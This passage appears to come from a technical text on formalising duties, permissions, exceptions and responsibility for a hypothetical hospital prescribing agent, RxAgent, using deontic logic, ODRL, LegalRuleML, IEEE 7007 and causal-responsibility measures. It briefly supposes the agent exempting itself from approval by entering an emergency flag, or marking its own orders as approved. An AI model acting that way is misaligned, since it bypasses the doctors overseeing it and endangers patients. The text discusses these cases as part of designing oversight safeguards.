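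People tend to check an agent less once they begin to trust it, so they collect less evidence about it. Under a staged design like Utah's, the ward would have fewer outcomes to count once doctors stopped reviewing every renewal, and it should not count unchecked renewals as good ones. A change to the agent's model also makes the old counts unreliable, because they describe the behaviour of a different program. The ward should therefore store each opinion with the software version, patient group and period it covers, and keep checking a random sample of renewals after Haas has stopped worrying about them.

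## Writing duties, permissions and ethical requirements as rules

A trust record can show that Haas no longer checks any of RxAgent's renewals, but not that she should check a sample. To express that duty, the ward needs norms, which are rules that make an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden for the holder of a role.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that studies such notions. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists the permissible, the forbidden and the obligatory among its subjects, along with claims and powers. One operator, O, is enough to define the three main ones:

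| Formula | Reading | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| O p | p is obligatory | Basic |
| F p | p is forbidden | O ¬p |
| P p | p is permitted | ¬O ¬p |

The sign ¬ means "not". In standard deontic logic, which goes back to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, O p is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which all duties are fulfilled. Two of its axioms matter here:

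- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- D: ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

No axiom lets us infer p from O p. The ward can therefore record a breach without contradiction by stating both that RxAgent ought to ask for approval and that it did not ask.

An OWL class description cannot do this. The axiom that every released new order has a doctor's approval made the reasoner infer an approval that nobody had recorded. An author might instead define a class `CompliantOrder` for new orders that a doctor has approved. The reasoner could then sort orders into that class, but the definition would not imply that an order should belong to it.

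The usual workaround is to give each norm its own node, as the ward did with `perm1`. A query can then list, for example, every duty of the approver. But a reasoner treats `Obligation` and `Prohibition` as ordinary class names, so it will not detect a conflict between an obligation and a prohibition on the same action unless someone adds rules for that.

The table's definition of permission is also weaker than what a hospital usually means by the word. P p means only that p is not forbidden, whereas the ward's `perm1` records a permission the hospital granted. If nobody has considered whether RxAgent may text patients, no rule forbids it, but the hospital has not granted permission either.

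### A duty that arises from a breach

Many rules tell people what to do after they have broken another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library whose readers ought to return books on time and must pay a fine if they don't. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such rules are hard to formalise. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, but if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them that.

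Suppose RxAgent sends order 24, a new order, to the pharmacy without asking Haas. The hospital's rules and the facts look like this in standard deontic logic:

```
1   O ask               RxAgent ought to ask for approval
2   O(ask → ¬alarm)     It ought to be that if it asks, it raises no alarm
3   ¬ask → O alarm      If it does not ask, it ought to raise an alarm
4   ¬ask                It did not ask
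5   O ¬alarm            from 1 and 2, by axiom K
6   O alarm             from 3 and 4
```

Lines 5 and 6 contradict axiom D, although a nurse reading the four statements in English would find nothing wrong with them. The contradiction arises because the operator refers only to ideal worlds. RxAgent asks in all of these worlds, so none needs an alarm, and the operator cannot identify the best action in a world where the agent has failed to ask.

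Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, but lines 5 and 6 still hold. In the remaining systems, one such conflict makes everything obligatory, so Lund would have duties both to dispense every order and to dispense none.

Rewording lines 2 and 3 to have the same form causes a different problem, because a rule that the hospital wrote for a reason then follows trivially from another line. If line 3 becomes O(¬ask → alarm), to match line 2, it follows from line 1 alone, because the agent asks in every ideal world and the "if" part is never true there. O(¬ask → deleteChart) follows for the same reason. If line 2 becomes ask → O ¬alarm, to match line 3, it follows from line 4.

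Lines 1 and 6 also imply O(ask ∧ alarm), so RxAgent ought both to ask and to raise the alarm for not having asked. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. A program that used the formula as an instruction would send Haas a request and a false alarm, even though the formula isn't a contradiction.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid these results with a conditional operator, O(alarm / ¬ask), which applies once it is settled that the agent will not ask. Their logic derives two obligations for RxAgent from the hospital's rules, an ideal one to ask and raise no alarm, and an actual one to raise the alarm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the two obligations cannot both guide action because nobody can fulfil both. This objection is less serious on a ward, because RxAgent needs the actual obligation to choose its next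 step, while an investigator needs the ideal one to establish what went wrong.

Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found in 2017 that Carmo and Jones's conditions conflict, and Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022, according to *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026). *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also gives conditional duties their own operator, which makes Chisholm's four sentences consistent. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) uses iALC, a variant of description logic, and treats laws as things that an ontology describes instead of putting the obligation operator O in front of each sentence.

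A simpler remedy for order 24 is to store each duty with the time when it applies. The duty to ask ran until the agent sent the order, and the duty to raise an alarm began at that moment, so they never overlap. Timing does not help with every case. Suppose the ward's fridge ought to contain no expired insulin, and any expired insulin in it ought to carry a red label. While an expired box is there, the duties to remove it and to label it apply at the same time. Having both duties is acceptable for the ward because Lund can do both, but a logic that depends on separate times cannot handle them.

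### Exceptions and ranked rules

An emergency exception resembles an alarm after a breach, but nobody has done anything wrong. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction, the hospital wants adrenaline released at once, without waiting for Haas. In ordinary logic, the rules "every new order needs approval first" and "emergency orders do not need approval first" contradict each other as soon as somebody enters an emergency order.

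Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, has rules that hold unless something stronger defeats them. A double arrow marks such a rule, and the author ranks pairs of rules that could clash:

```
r1:  newOrder                              ⇒  O approvalFirst
r2:  newOrder, emergency                   ⇒  ¬O approvalFirst
r3:  newOrder, emergency, recordedAllergy  ⇒  O approvalFirst

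r2 > r1
r3 > r2
```

To reach a conclusion, the program must find a supporting rule whose conditions are all met. It must also check that each rule for the opposite conclusion either has an unmet condition or is weaker than a supporting rule whose conditions are met.

| Recorded facts | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New order | r1 | Approval first |
| New order, emergency | r1, r2 | No approval needed, because r2 beats r1 |
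| New order, emergency, allergy to the drug | r1, r2, r3 | Approval first, because r3 beats r2 |

Each new fact in the table reverses the previous result. OWL alone cannot express these exceptions because an OWL reasoner never withdraws a conclusion when it receives a new fact. KAoS similarly resolves clashes between policies using numbered priorities.

If the author forgets to rank r3 against r2, the two rules block each other for an emergency order with an allergy, and the program concludes neither that approval is necessary nor that it isn't. Drawing no conclusion is acceptable in a logic, but the software that releases orders still has to do something, so the hospital must give it a default. Holding the order and calling a doctor is probably right for most drugs, but with adrenaline the delay might kill the patient.

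With this ranking, a lot also depends on whether `emergency` is entered correctly. If RxAgent could enter that fact itself, it could misread a chart and exempt itself from approval. A nurse or doctor should enter it, and the knowledge base should record who did.

Ranking can help with Chisholm's puzzle too, though the author must be careful about which rule loses. For order 24, the duty to raise an alarm should defeat the duty not to raise one. It should leave the duty to ask untouched, or the breach will look like an authorised exception. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo designed an operator for this purpose:

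```
newOrder  ⇒  O ask ⊗ O alarm
```

The rule requires RxAgent to ask, and to raise an alarm if it does not. The second duty applies only when the agent has broken the first, and raising the alarm makes up for the breach but does not erase it.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a related approach using answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy a program's rules. It represents norms as constraints that other conditions can pre-empt. A strict constraint against sending a new order without asking would rule out every set of facts that contains the breach, so the solver could draw no conclusions about order 24. If the constraint can be pre-empted, the solver can return a set of facts that includes both the breach and what ought to follow.

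### ODRL and LegalRuleML

A hospital that wants to exchange its rules with a software supplier needs a common format for them. ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, is a format for policies about the use of content and services, which W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines. Its policies are RDF, so they fit into the ward's knowledge base (web addresses shortened):

```
:wardPolicy a odrl:Set ;
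    odrl:conflict odrl:prohibit ;
    odrl:permission [
        odrl:assignee :rxAgent ;
        odrl:action   :issue ;
        odrl:target   :routineRenewals ] ;
    odrl:obligation [
        odrl:assignee :rxAgent ;
        odrl:action   :askApproval ;
        odrl:target   :newOrders ;
        odrl:consequence [
            odrl:action :raiseAlarm ] ] .
```

The policy permits RxAgent to issue routine renewals and obliges it to ask for approval of new orders. ODRL has no built-in action for asking a doctor for approval, so the ward has to add one to the vocabulary. The consequence is a duty that takes effect if the agent breaks the obligation, while a remedy follows when somebody breaks a prohibition. W3C groups both under a general property called failure.

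ODRL can therefore express Chisholm's alarm rule, but under its information model, the original obligation remains due alongside the consequence after a breach. That works for an unpaid fee, which a customer can still pay along with a penalty. But RxAgent cannot ask for approval before sending an order it has already sent, so the policy would require something impossible, much like the pragmatic oddity.

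The word "duty" also has several uses in ODRL. A W3C draft of a formal semantics for the language lists four: obligation, condition, consequence and remedy. A duty inside a permission is a condition. If the ward attached `askApproval` to the permission to issue new orders, an agent that did not ask would lack permission to issue them. If the ward made the same duty a separate obligation, the agent would have to ask for approval even if it never issued an order.

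LegalRuleML is an XML format for the rules in legal texts, and OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains it. It borrows from defeasible logic and can express more about law than ODRL:

| | ODRL | LegalRuleML |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Permission, prohibition, duty | Obligation, permission, prohibition, right |
| Exceptions | Conditions on each rule, and one conflict setting for the policy | Strict and defeasible rules, with one named rule overriding another |
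| After a breach | Consequence or remedy | Penalties and reparations, including ordered lists of duties like Governatori and Rotolo's |
| Definitions | No separate kind of rule | Rules that define a term, distinct from rules that prescribe conduct |
| Link to the law | Not a main feature | Source text, jurisdiction, period of validity and rival interpretations |

LegalRuleML and ODRL handle the emergency exception differently. In LegalRuleML, an author writes the exception as its own rule and states that it overrides the approval rule. In ODRL, one conflict setting applies to the whole policy. A W3C draft (2016) gives three options: permissions always override prohibitions, prohibitions always override permissions, or any conflict makes the policy invalid, which is the default. If the ward chose the first option so that adrenaline could be released, permissions would also override every other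 conflicting prohibition in the policy. The author can instead add "not in an emergency" to the prohibition. This works for one exception, but with five the condition will be hard to read.

ODRL is the better choice for telling another system what it may do with the ward's charts. LegalRuleML's links to the source text are worth the extra work when translating the hospital's medication policy and the statutes behind it, because lawyers will want to check each rule against the paragraph it came from. Both formats only store the rules, so somebody still has to supply an engine that applies them.

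### Commitments from creation to discharge

Policies bind whoever holds a role, but much of the ward's work depends on promises between particular people. The earlier record of Haas's promise to decide on new orders within an hour had no place for events, so nobody could tell from it whether she had kept her word. Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh, who study systems of independent software agents, write a commitment as

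C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. Haas's promise, for a new order x, becomes:

```
C(haas, lund, proposed(x), decidedWithinHour(x))
```

The promise covers every new order, so each one gets a copy of the commitment. For order 17 it goes through these states:

| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Haas makes the promise | Conditional: she owes nothing yet |
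| 09:10 | RxAgent proposes a dose for order 17 | Detached: she owes Lund a decision by 10:10 |
| 09:40 | Haas approves the order | Discharged |

If 10:10 had passed without a decision, Haas would have violated the commitment. If the shift had ended without any new order, the commitment would have expired without Haas violating it.

The parties can also change a commitment before it is fulfilled. Lund can release Haas from it, for instance if the patient has gone home. Haas can cancel it, which is harmless while it is conditional but a violation once it is detached. If Lund's shift ends, Lund can assign the claim to the next pharmacist, who becomes the creditor. If Haas has to go to an operating theatre at 09:20, she can delegate the commitment to another doctor, who becomes the debtor. The ward has to decide in advance whether Haas still owes Lund anything if that doctor forgets.

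Each of these changes follows from an event that both sides can observe, such as a message, an approval or the passing of a deadline. The notation doesn't depend on what Haas intended at seven o'clock, so it also works for promises that RxAgent sends, with the hospital as debtor. A query over dated events can compute the states.

An agent can violate a commitment without being at fault. Haas, for example, may have spent the hour resuscitating a patient. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, note that an accountability process lets an agent point out mitigating circumstances and so avoid sanctions for things outside its control. Haas owes Lund a decision, but she is accountable to the medication safety committee, so the knowledge base should not assume that a debtor is accountable to every creditor.

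### From patient autonomy to a checkable rule

The principle "respect the patient's autonomy" is harder to check than a commitment to decide within an hour because it specifies neither an action nor a deadline. In *An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements*, Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues (2023) propose a method for deriving requirements from such principles. They call these "ethicality requirements", by analogy with reliability requirements, rather than "ethical requirements" because the system is supposed to be ethical, while the requirements themselves are neither ethical nor unethical.

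The method first breaks a principle down into concepts from an ontology and then uses these to guide the person who writes the requirements. Guizzardi and Guizzardi (2024), in *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering*, summarise it with examples for a driverless car:

| Principle | Concepts | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (do good) | Gain events, which further what a stakeholder intends | Choose the quicker route |
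| Nonmaleficence (do no harm) | Loss events, which damage what a stakeholder intends | Keep enough distance when overtaking |
| Autonomy | Delegation, with the duties, permissions and powers it creates | Do not change the destination unless the passenger asks |
| Explicability | Decisions, options and criteria | Explain why the car chose this route |

They had not yet analysed justice. Autonomy here means a balance between the decisions a person keeps and those the person delegates to the system, so the analyst has to identify the delegations and ask what each party may, must or can do under them.

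*Legal powers, subjections, disabilities and immunities* (2023) separates relations about conduct, such as right and duty, from powers, which let one party create new legal relations. Its example is the power to marry two people. On the ward, Haas's approval gives Lund a new permission to dispense. If RxAgent marks a new order as approved, it does something forbidden, and it also lacks the power to approve, so the order is still unapproved and Lund still may not dispense it.

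To apply the method to RxAgent, somebody has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | This ward's answer | Another reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose autonomy? | The patient's | The doctor's, since the agent takes over her decisions too |
| 2. Which decision does that person keep? | Whether to go on taking a drug | Also which of two equivalent drugs to take |
| 3. What position follows for RxAgent? | No permission to renew a drug the patient has refused | A duty to tell the doctor of the refusal before renewing |
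| 4. What counts as a refusal? | An entry by a nurse or doctor in the chart | Also tablets left untouched for three days |
| 5. How long does it last? | Until the patient withdraws it | Until the current supply ends |
| 6. What if the chart contains nothing? | RxAgent may renew | RxAgent needs recorded consent |

The ontology helps most with choices 2 and 3, where it lists a few positions for the analyst to consider but doesn't choose among them. It gives her little help with choices 4 to 6, which a patient is likely to notice more than the others. Under this ward's answer to choice 6, for example, a patient who told only his wife that he wanted to stop will get another month of tablets.

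With the choices made, the rule fits into a SHACL shape with a query inside it (prefixes left out):

```
:RefusalShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass :RoutineRenewal ;
    sh:sparql [
        sh:message "Renewal of a drug the patient had refused" ;
        sh:select """
            SELECT $this WHERE {
              $this :forPatient ?p ; :ofDrug ?d ; :issuedAt ?t .
              ?r a :Refusal ; :byPatient ?p ;
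                 :ofDrug ?d ; :recordedAt ?s .
              FILTER ( ?s <= ?t )
              FILTER NOT EXISTS {
                ?w a :Withdrawal ; :ofRefusal ?r ;
                   :recordedAt ?u .
                FILTER ( ?u <= ?t ) }
            }""" ] .
```

The query looks for a refusal of the same drug by the same patient before the renewal went out, excluding refusals the patient had withdrawn by then. If a nurse entered a refusal on Sunday and RxAgent issued order 18 on Monday, the validator reports order 18. To prevent the breach, the guard in front of the ordering system has to run a similar query before each renewal goes out.

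Someone who reads only the shape will see a precise rule about refusals but not the six choices behind it. The hospital should store each choice beside the rule, with the name of whoever made it.

Guizzardi and colleagues validated the method by comparing their requirements for the driverless car with those from a similar case, and by checking how much of the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI it covered. Both are checks of coverage by the method's own developers. These checks don't show whether two analysts with the same principle would write similar rules, and one of the developers' examples gives some reason to doubt that they would. It lists "the car has the duty to follow traffic laws" as an autonomy requirement, although many analysts would put it under harm to other road users. In 2024 Guizzardi and Guizzardi were still hoping to evaluate the method on real cases.

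### What IEEE 7007-2021 defines

A hospital that buys a robot as well as software may want a vocabulary for norms that other suppliers share. The engineering association IEEE published one in 2021 as IEEE 7007, a standard for robots and automation systems. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, describe its five ontologies:

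| Ontology | Examples of what it defines |
|---|---|
| Top level | Agent, plan, process, event, situation |
| Norms and ethical principles | Norm, ethical theory, agent role, action rationale, ethical dilemma |
| Data privacy and protection | Personal data, consent, access policy, controller |
| Transparency and accountability | Explanation, audience, transparency concern |
| Ethical violation management | Norm violation, ethical behaviour monitor, responsibility ascription |

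The standard defines these terms in Common Logic, which is more expressive than OWL. It does not specify any norms or ethical theory, so RxAgent's supplier could conform to its vocabulary even with a terrible medication policy. Whether an autonomous system acting alone can bear responsibility for violating a norm is disputed, but the standard's definitions rule it out.

Houghtaling and colleagues work through a scenario in which a robot advises human teams during a flood. The robot must recommend sending emergency services to areas at high risk, and must not recommend evacuating people into an unsafe area. They translate part of the model into OWL and write the two norms in SWRL, a language for if-then rules over OWL data. The prohibition comes to roughly this:

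```
unsafe(?area) ∧ destination(?evacuation, ?area)
    ∧ constrains(?norm, ?evacuation)
  →  activated(?norm) ∧ disabled(?evacuation)
```

The norm is an individual in the data, and the rule gives it the state "activated" and gives the evacuation the state "disabled". These states are ordinary facts, so a separate program has to read them and hold back the recommendation. The rule also applies only to areas that somebody has recorded as unsafe, so an area that nobody has inspected counts as a possible destination. A cautious emergency service would probably want to exclude such areas until somebody has recorded them as safe.

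There is little evidence that the standard has been used. It contains four example use cases, and the article adds short examples of robots that deliver medicine and the flood scenario, which is adapted from earlier work. These all illustrate the vocabulary, and the article reports no working robot that uses it. Its authors expect better validation as people build and deploy applications. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active and suggests using it as a guideline or as a reference taxonomy for people from different fields. The definitions are already good enough for those uses, which are less demanding than controlling a robot.

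### Finding conflicts and deciding them

Two of the article's medical examples conflict. In one, an elderly person refuses to take medicine at the prescribed time, and the care agent accepts this out of respect for autonomy. In the other, a care robot does not dispense medicine on time, and a human operator may find that it has violated the norm against doing harm. IEEE 7007 has a class, Ethical Dilemma, for actions whose norms conflict. The ward can use the class to record such a case, but the class includes no method for finding or resolving one.

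Suppose the ward has these two rules:

- RxAgent must renew insulin before the patient's supply runs out.
- RxAgent must not renew a drug that the patient has refused.

As with the KAoS policies, a reasoner can find the overlap before any patient is involved, because the ontology allows an insulin renewal to also be a renewal of a refused drug.

Conflicts that depend on time are harder to find. If RxAgent must issue a renewal by eight o'clock but must not issue it before the kidney result arrives, the rules are compatible on most days and conflict only when the result arrives after eight. A checker can look for such a case by treating the rules and their deadlines as conditions and searching for a sequence of events under which the agent cannot satisfy them all. The sequence it finds, such as "supply ends at eight, result arrives at nine", is much more useful to a pharmacist than being told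 only that the rules conflict.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites one tool for analysing rules of this sort, LEGOS-SLEEC (SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). The University of Toronto's *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository* lists rules for systems such as an autonomous car, together with the expertise of the people involved, and marks in blue the rules that those people corrected after a tool had checked them.

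The ward could resolve the insulin conflict by ranking refusal above renewal, ranking renewal above refusal, or excluding refused drugs from the renewal rule and requiring RxAgent to call Haas at once. The last option seems best, because a patient who refuses insulin may be exercising a right or may be confused by low blood sugar, and a doctor has to see the patient to tell which. A program cannot derive this answer from the two rules, because it depends on medical knowledge and on a view about how far a hospital should go along with a dangerous choice.

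Who may decide depends on the kind of conflict. If the pharmacy's software supplier has entered a deadline wrongly, Lund can have it corrected. A choice between a patient's wishes and a patient's health belongs to the medication safety committee, preferably with patients represented on it. Neither Lund nor the committee can set aside a legal duty, so a conflict with a statute has to go to the hospital's lawyers, and perhaps to a regulator who can grant a waiver, as Utah's did. The engineer who maintains the rules can easily add a ranking such as r2 > r1, and it will pass every technical check, but the engineer should not settle any of these conflicts alone.

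ODRL's conflict settings determine when a person decides how to resolve a clash between rules. If prohibitions always win, somebody has decided all future clashes in advance, without seeing them. The default setting makes the policy invalid, which forces a person to look at each clash, but if this happens at three in the morning, RxAgent is left with no permissions. The ward could use the default while it tests a new policy, then let prohibitions win once the policy is in use, with an instruction to hold the order and call the doctor on duty. The doctor then decides about that one patient, and the committee decides later whether to change the rule.

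## Working out who is responsible for an outcome

After a patient has been harmed, the medication safety committee can look up who had which duty in the ward's knowledge base. To work out who is responsible for the harm, it also needs a model of what each agent could have done and what each knew or should have known. For example, a RACI table may list Haas as accountable for an order she couldn't have stopped, or the chart on her screen may have lacked a crucial result. Cranefield and Oren treat this attribution of responsibility as a separate stage from giving and judging accounts.

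Suppose the hospital sends every order for one high-risk drug to three reviewers: Haas, Lund and a second doctor, Brandt. They vote without seeing each other's votes, and the patient gets the drug unless at least two object. RxAgent proposes ten times the right dose, all three approve it, and the dose injures the patient.

### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and analyse its parts separately. The actor can be an AI system, an individual person or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as an injury. They mark an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions with a star to keep them apart from human ones, which makes seven types of occurrence. "Is responsible for" has four senses:

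| Sense | When A is responsible for O | The wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O, though not necessarily the only one | RxAgent's proposal and the approvals |
| Role | A's role carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning O | RxAgent had the task of calculating the dose; the reviewers had a duty to check it |
| Legal liability (here, for negligence) | A breached a duty of care, the breach caused the harm, and the duty covers harm of that kind | Depends on how carefully each reviewer checked |
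| Moral | A caused O, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it | Depends on what each reviewer could see and do |

Responsibility in the moral sense has two stages. An actor who meets the conditions in the table is the author of the outcome, and others can reasonably ask for the actor's reasons. The actor is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect. A doctor who knowingly gives a dangerous dose because nothing else could save the patient is the author of the side effects, but she may have done nothing wrong.

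Negligence requires both causation and a breached duty. Moral responsibility also requires causation, and blame requires a breached duty, but neither condition is sufficient. Porter and colleagues mention NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. They think investigators can use the word safely if they remember that causation is only one of the conditions. Listing Lund's approval as a cause in the ward's knowledge base therefore does not amount to blaming Lund.

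RxAgent can appear only in the first two rows. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Institutions can appear in all four rows, and an employer such as the hospital may also be liable for an employee's negligence. An inquiry therefore cannot examine only RxAgent, even if its calculation was the most obvious mistake.

An ontology therefore needs a separate node for each finding, with an actor, a sense of responsibility and an occurrence. Lund may be causally responsible for the release of the order but not for RxAgent's calculation, and a triple that links Lund to "the incident" would not record this difference. Porter and colleagues draw such findings as a network and illustrate their method with a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed vessel. They begin with causes and then consider roles, liability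 and moral responsibility, but note that an investigator could begin with roles instead.

### How much each approval contributed

The everyday test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If Haas had objected, the other two approvals would still have released the order. The same is true of Lund and Brandt, so by this test none of the approvals was a cause, which is hard to believe when all three approved the dose.

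Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions for the outcome. Haas's and Lund's approvals together were sufficient to release the order, but neither would have been sufficient alone. Haas's approval is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so are Lund's and Brandt's.

This test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree. They describe a situation with variables and equations, which for the three reviewers look like this:

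```
haas, lund, brandt    1 = approves, 0 = objects
released              1 if haas + lund + brandt ≥ 2, otherwise 0
```

An approval counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after some change to the other variables. Further conditions exclude false causes. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the agent's own choice decides the outcome. Haas's vote decides nothing as things stand. If Brandt had objected, however, the order would have gone out with her approval and stopped without it. One change is enough, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2. Lund and Brandt also have a degree of 1/2.

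If only two of the three had approved, each of those two would have had a degree of 1, because either could have stopped the order by objecting. The third, who objected, would have had a degree of 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each voter in an 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, since five others must switch before a single vote can change the result. In a 1001–0 election, the degree is 1/501.

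These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. The three reviewers' degrees add up to 1.5, so a hospital could not use them to divide compensation. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately left out intentions and alternative courses of action, so the degrees do not measure moral responsibility.

There is some evidence that the degrees match people's judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each member's count was from the right number. The result may not carry over to settings such as a hospital inquiry, where people are worried about their careers and patients.

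Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect before acting, given what it knows. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose Haas should have recognised the dose as wrong. Before voting, she thinks that each colleague will approve with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other:

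| The other two reviewers | Probability | Haas's degree of responsibility if she approves |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 0.81 | 1/2 |
| One approves | 0.18 | 1 |
| Neither approves | 0.01 | 0 |

Her degree of blame is 0.81 × 1/2 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.585. It is higher than 1/2 because she might have had the deciding vote.

### Outcomes that nobody could have prevented alone

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, called counterfactual responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

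No reviewer had the strategy that the definition requires, one that would stop the order however the others voted. Haas could have objected, but the order would still have gone out if Lund and Brandt approved it, and the other two were in the same position. The reviewers could easily have prevented the patient's injury together, yet none of them is counterfactually responsible for it, so there is a responsibility gap. The gap would remain even if Brandt had objected. Haas and Lund would then each have a degree of responsibility of 1, but neither would be counterfactually responsible, because neither could have been certain of stopping the order.

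Jiang and Naumov explain the definition with factories that can dump a pollutant into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Two factories dump everything they have at the same time:

| Factory A | Factory B | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Both A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither, so there is a gap |

The last row is the strangest. Each factory has enough to kill the fish by itself, yet neither is responsible, because the other would have killed the fish anyway.

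The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" in an older sense in 2004. He argued that people can fairly hold a machine's maker or operator responsible only if that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so eventually neither of them can predict it, and people cannot fairly blame the machine either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

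The gap among the reviewers comes from the voting rule, so changing the rule can close it. That gap would exist even if a junior doctor had proposed the dose. Changing the voting rule cannot close Matthias's gap, which comes from the machine's learning and would exist even if one person supervised one machine.

Porter and colleagues answer arguments like Matthias's by saying that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions involved with the system, unless it can disappear. This assumes what Matthias denies, since Porter and colleagues' own conditions of control and foresight could fail for every person involved. A better reply is that foresight can be general. If tests show that RxAgent gets one dose in 5,000 badly wrong, the hospital can foresee that some patient will receive a wrong dose, though not which patient. Its decision to use the agent with a weak check then meets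 the foresight condition. This reply does not work for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed, so Matthias's argument still applies to some cases.

### Responsibility for the gap

Jiang and Naumov's remedy for their kind of gap starts with the order in which agents decide. Suppose both factories have 20 kg, A decides first, and B knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish dies whatever B does, but A could not have guaranteed its survival because B might have dumped later. The gap now remains only when A dumps.

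But A could have avoided the gap by holding back, because any later death would then have been B's responsibility. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for nobody being responsible. In their less formal example, a conference paper goes without a review. Whoever the chair assigned the paper to is responsible, but if the chair assigned it to nobody, there is a gap, and the chair is second-order responsible for the missing review.

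With a third factory, C, which also has 20 kg and decides last, the result depends on who dumps first:

| First to dump | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| C | C, in the first order |
| B | B, in the second order |
| A | A, in the third order |

Road traffic rules work on the same principle. Give-way signs establish which driver must decide based on the other's choice, so that somebody is responsible if they collide.

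Suppose the hospital now has its reviewers vote one after another, with Haas first, Lund second and Brandt last, each seeing the earlier votes. All three approve again. Nobody is counterfactually responsible, because Haas and Lund each needed someone else to object as well to block the order, and it already had its two approvals when Brandt voted.

Haas is second-order responsible, though. If she had objected, the order would have needed approval from both Lund and Brandt, so either of them could have stopped it. Lund is second-order responsible too, because an objection from Lund would have left the decision to Brandt. Brandt is not responsible at any order, even if he voted carelessly. A hospital that chooses this procedure should probably stop asking for a third vote after two approvals, since the third person can no longer affect the outcome.

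Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each decide once, in sequence, and some combination of their choices avoids the bad outcome, responsibility of order n or lower always closes the gap. A lower order is often enough, as with the three reviewers.

Finding out whether order d is enough can be very hard. The problem is Π₂ₖ₊₁-complete, where k is the order d. For order 1, a program has to decide whether a statement with three alternating layers is true, such as "for every choice of these agents there is a choice of that one such that for every choice of the rest…". Each further order adds two layers. Nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems, and most computer scientists expect them to get harder with each layer. A program can check all eight combinations of three yes-or-no votes, but 50 agents with one yes-or-no choice each have about a quadrillion combinations. A simple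 voting rule may still allow a proof by hand.

The result does not cover agents that act at the same time, like the reviewers in the original case. It also assumes that each agent acts once, whereas RxAgent may revise a dose several times. Shi (2024), whom Jiang and Naumov cite, covers games where agents can act repeatedly, but in those games the gap may close only at a much higher order.

It is also unclear what consequences a finding of third-order responsibility should have. Few people would punish factory A less than factory C for the same dumping just because A went first. The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest one that could have prevented the outcome, which in the original case is any two of the reviewers. Jiang and Naumov object that group responsibility spreads the blame and may lead the group's members to accuse one another. That objection is serious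 for a court or a disciplinary board. A safety committee that wants to repair a procedure may find group responsibility more useful, because it identifies the people who needed a way to coordinate.

### Probability and cost

A guarantee is a lot to ask on a ward, where objections can go astray and colleagues can change their minds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask instead how much an agent's choice raised the probability of the outcome. They compare the action the agent took, a, with an alternative, a′:

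δ = probability of the outcome after a − probability of the outcome after a′

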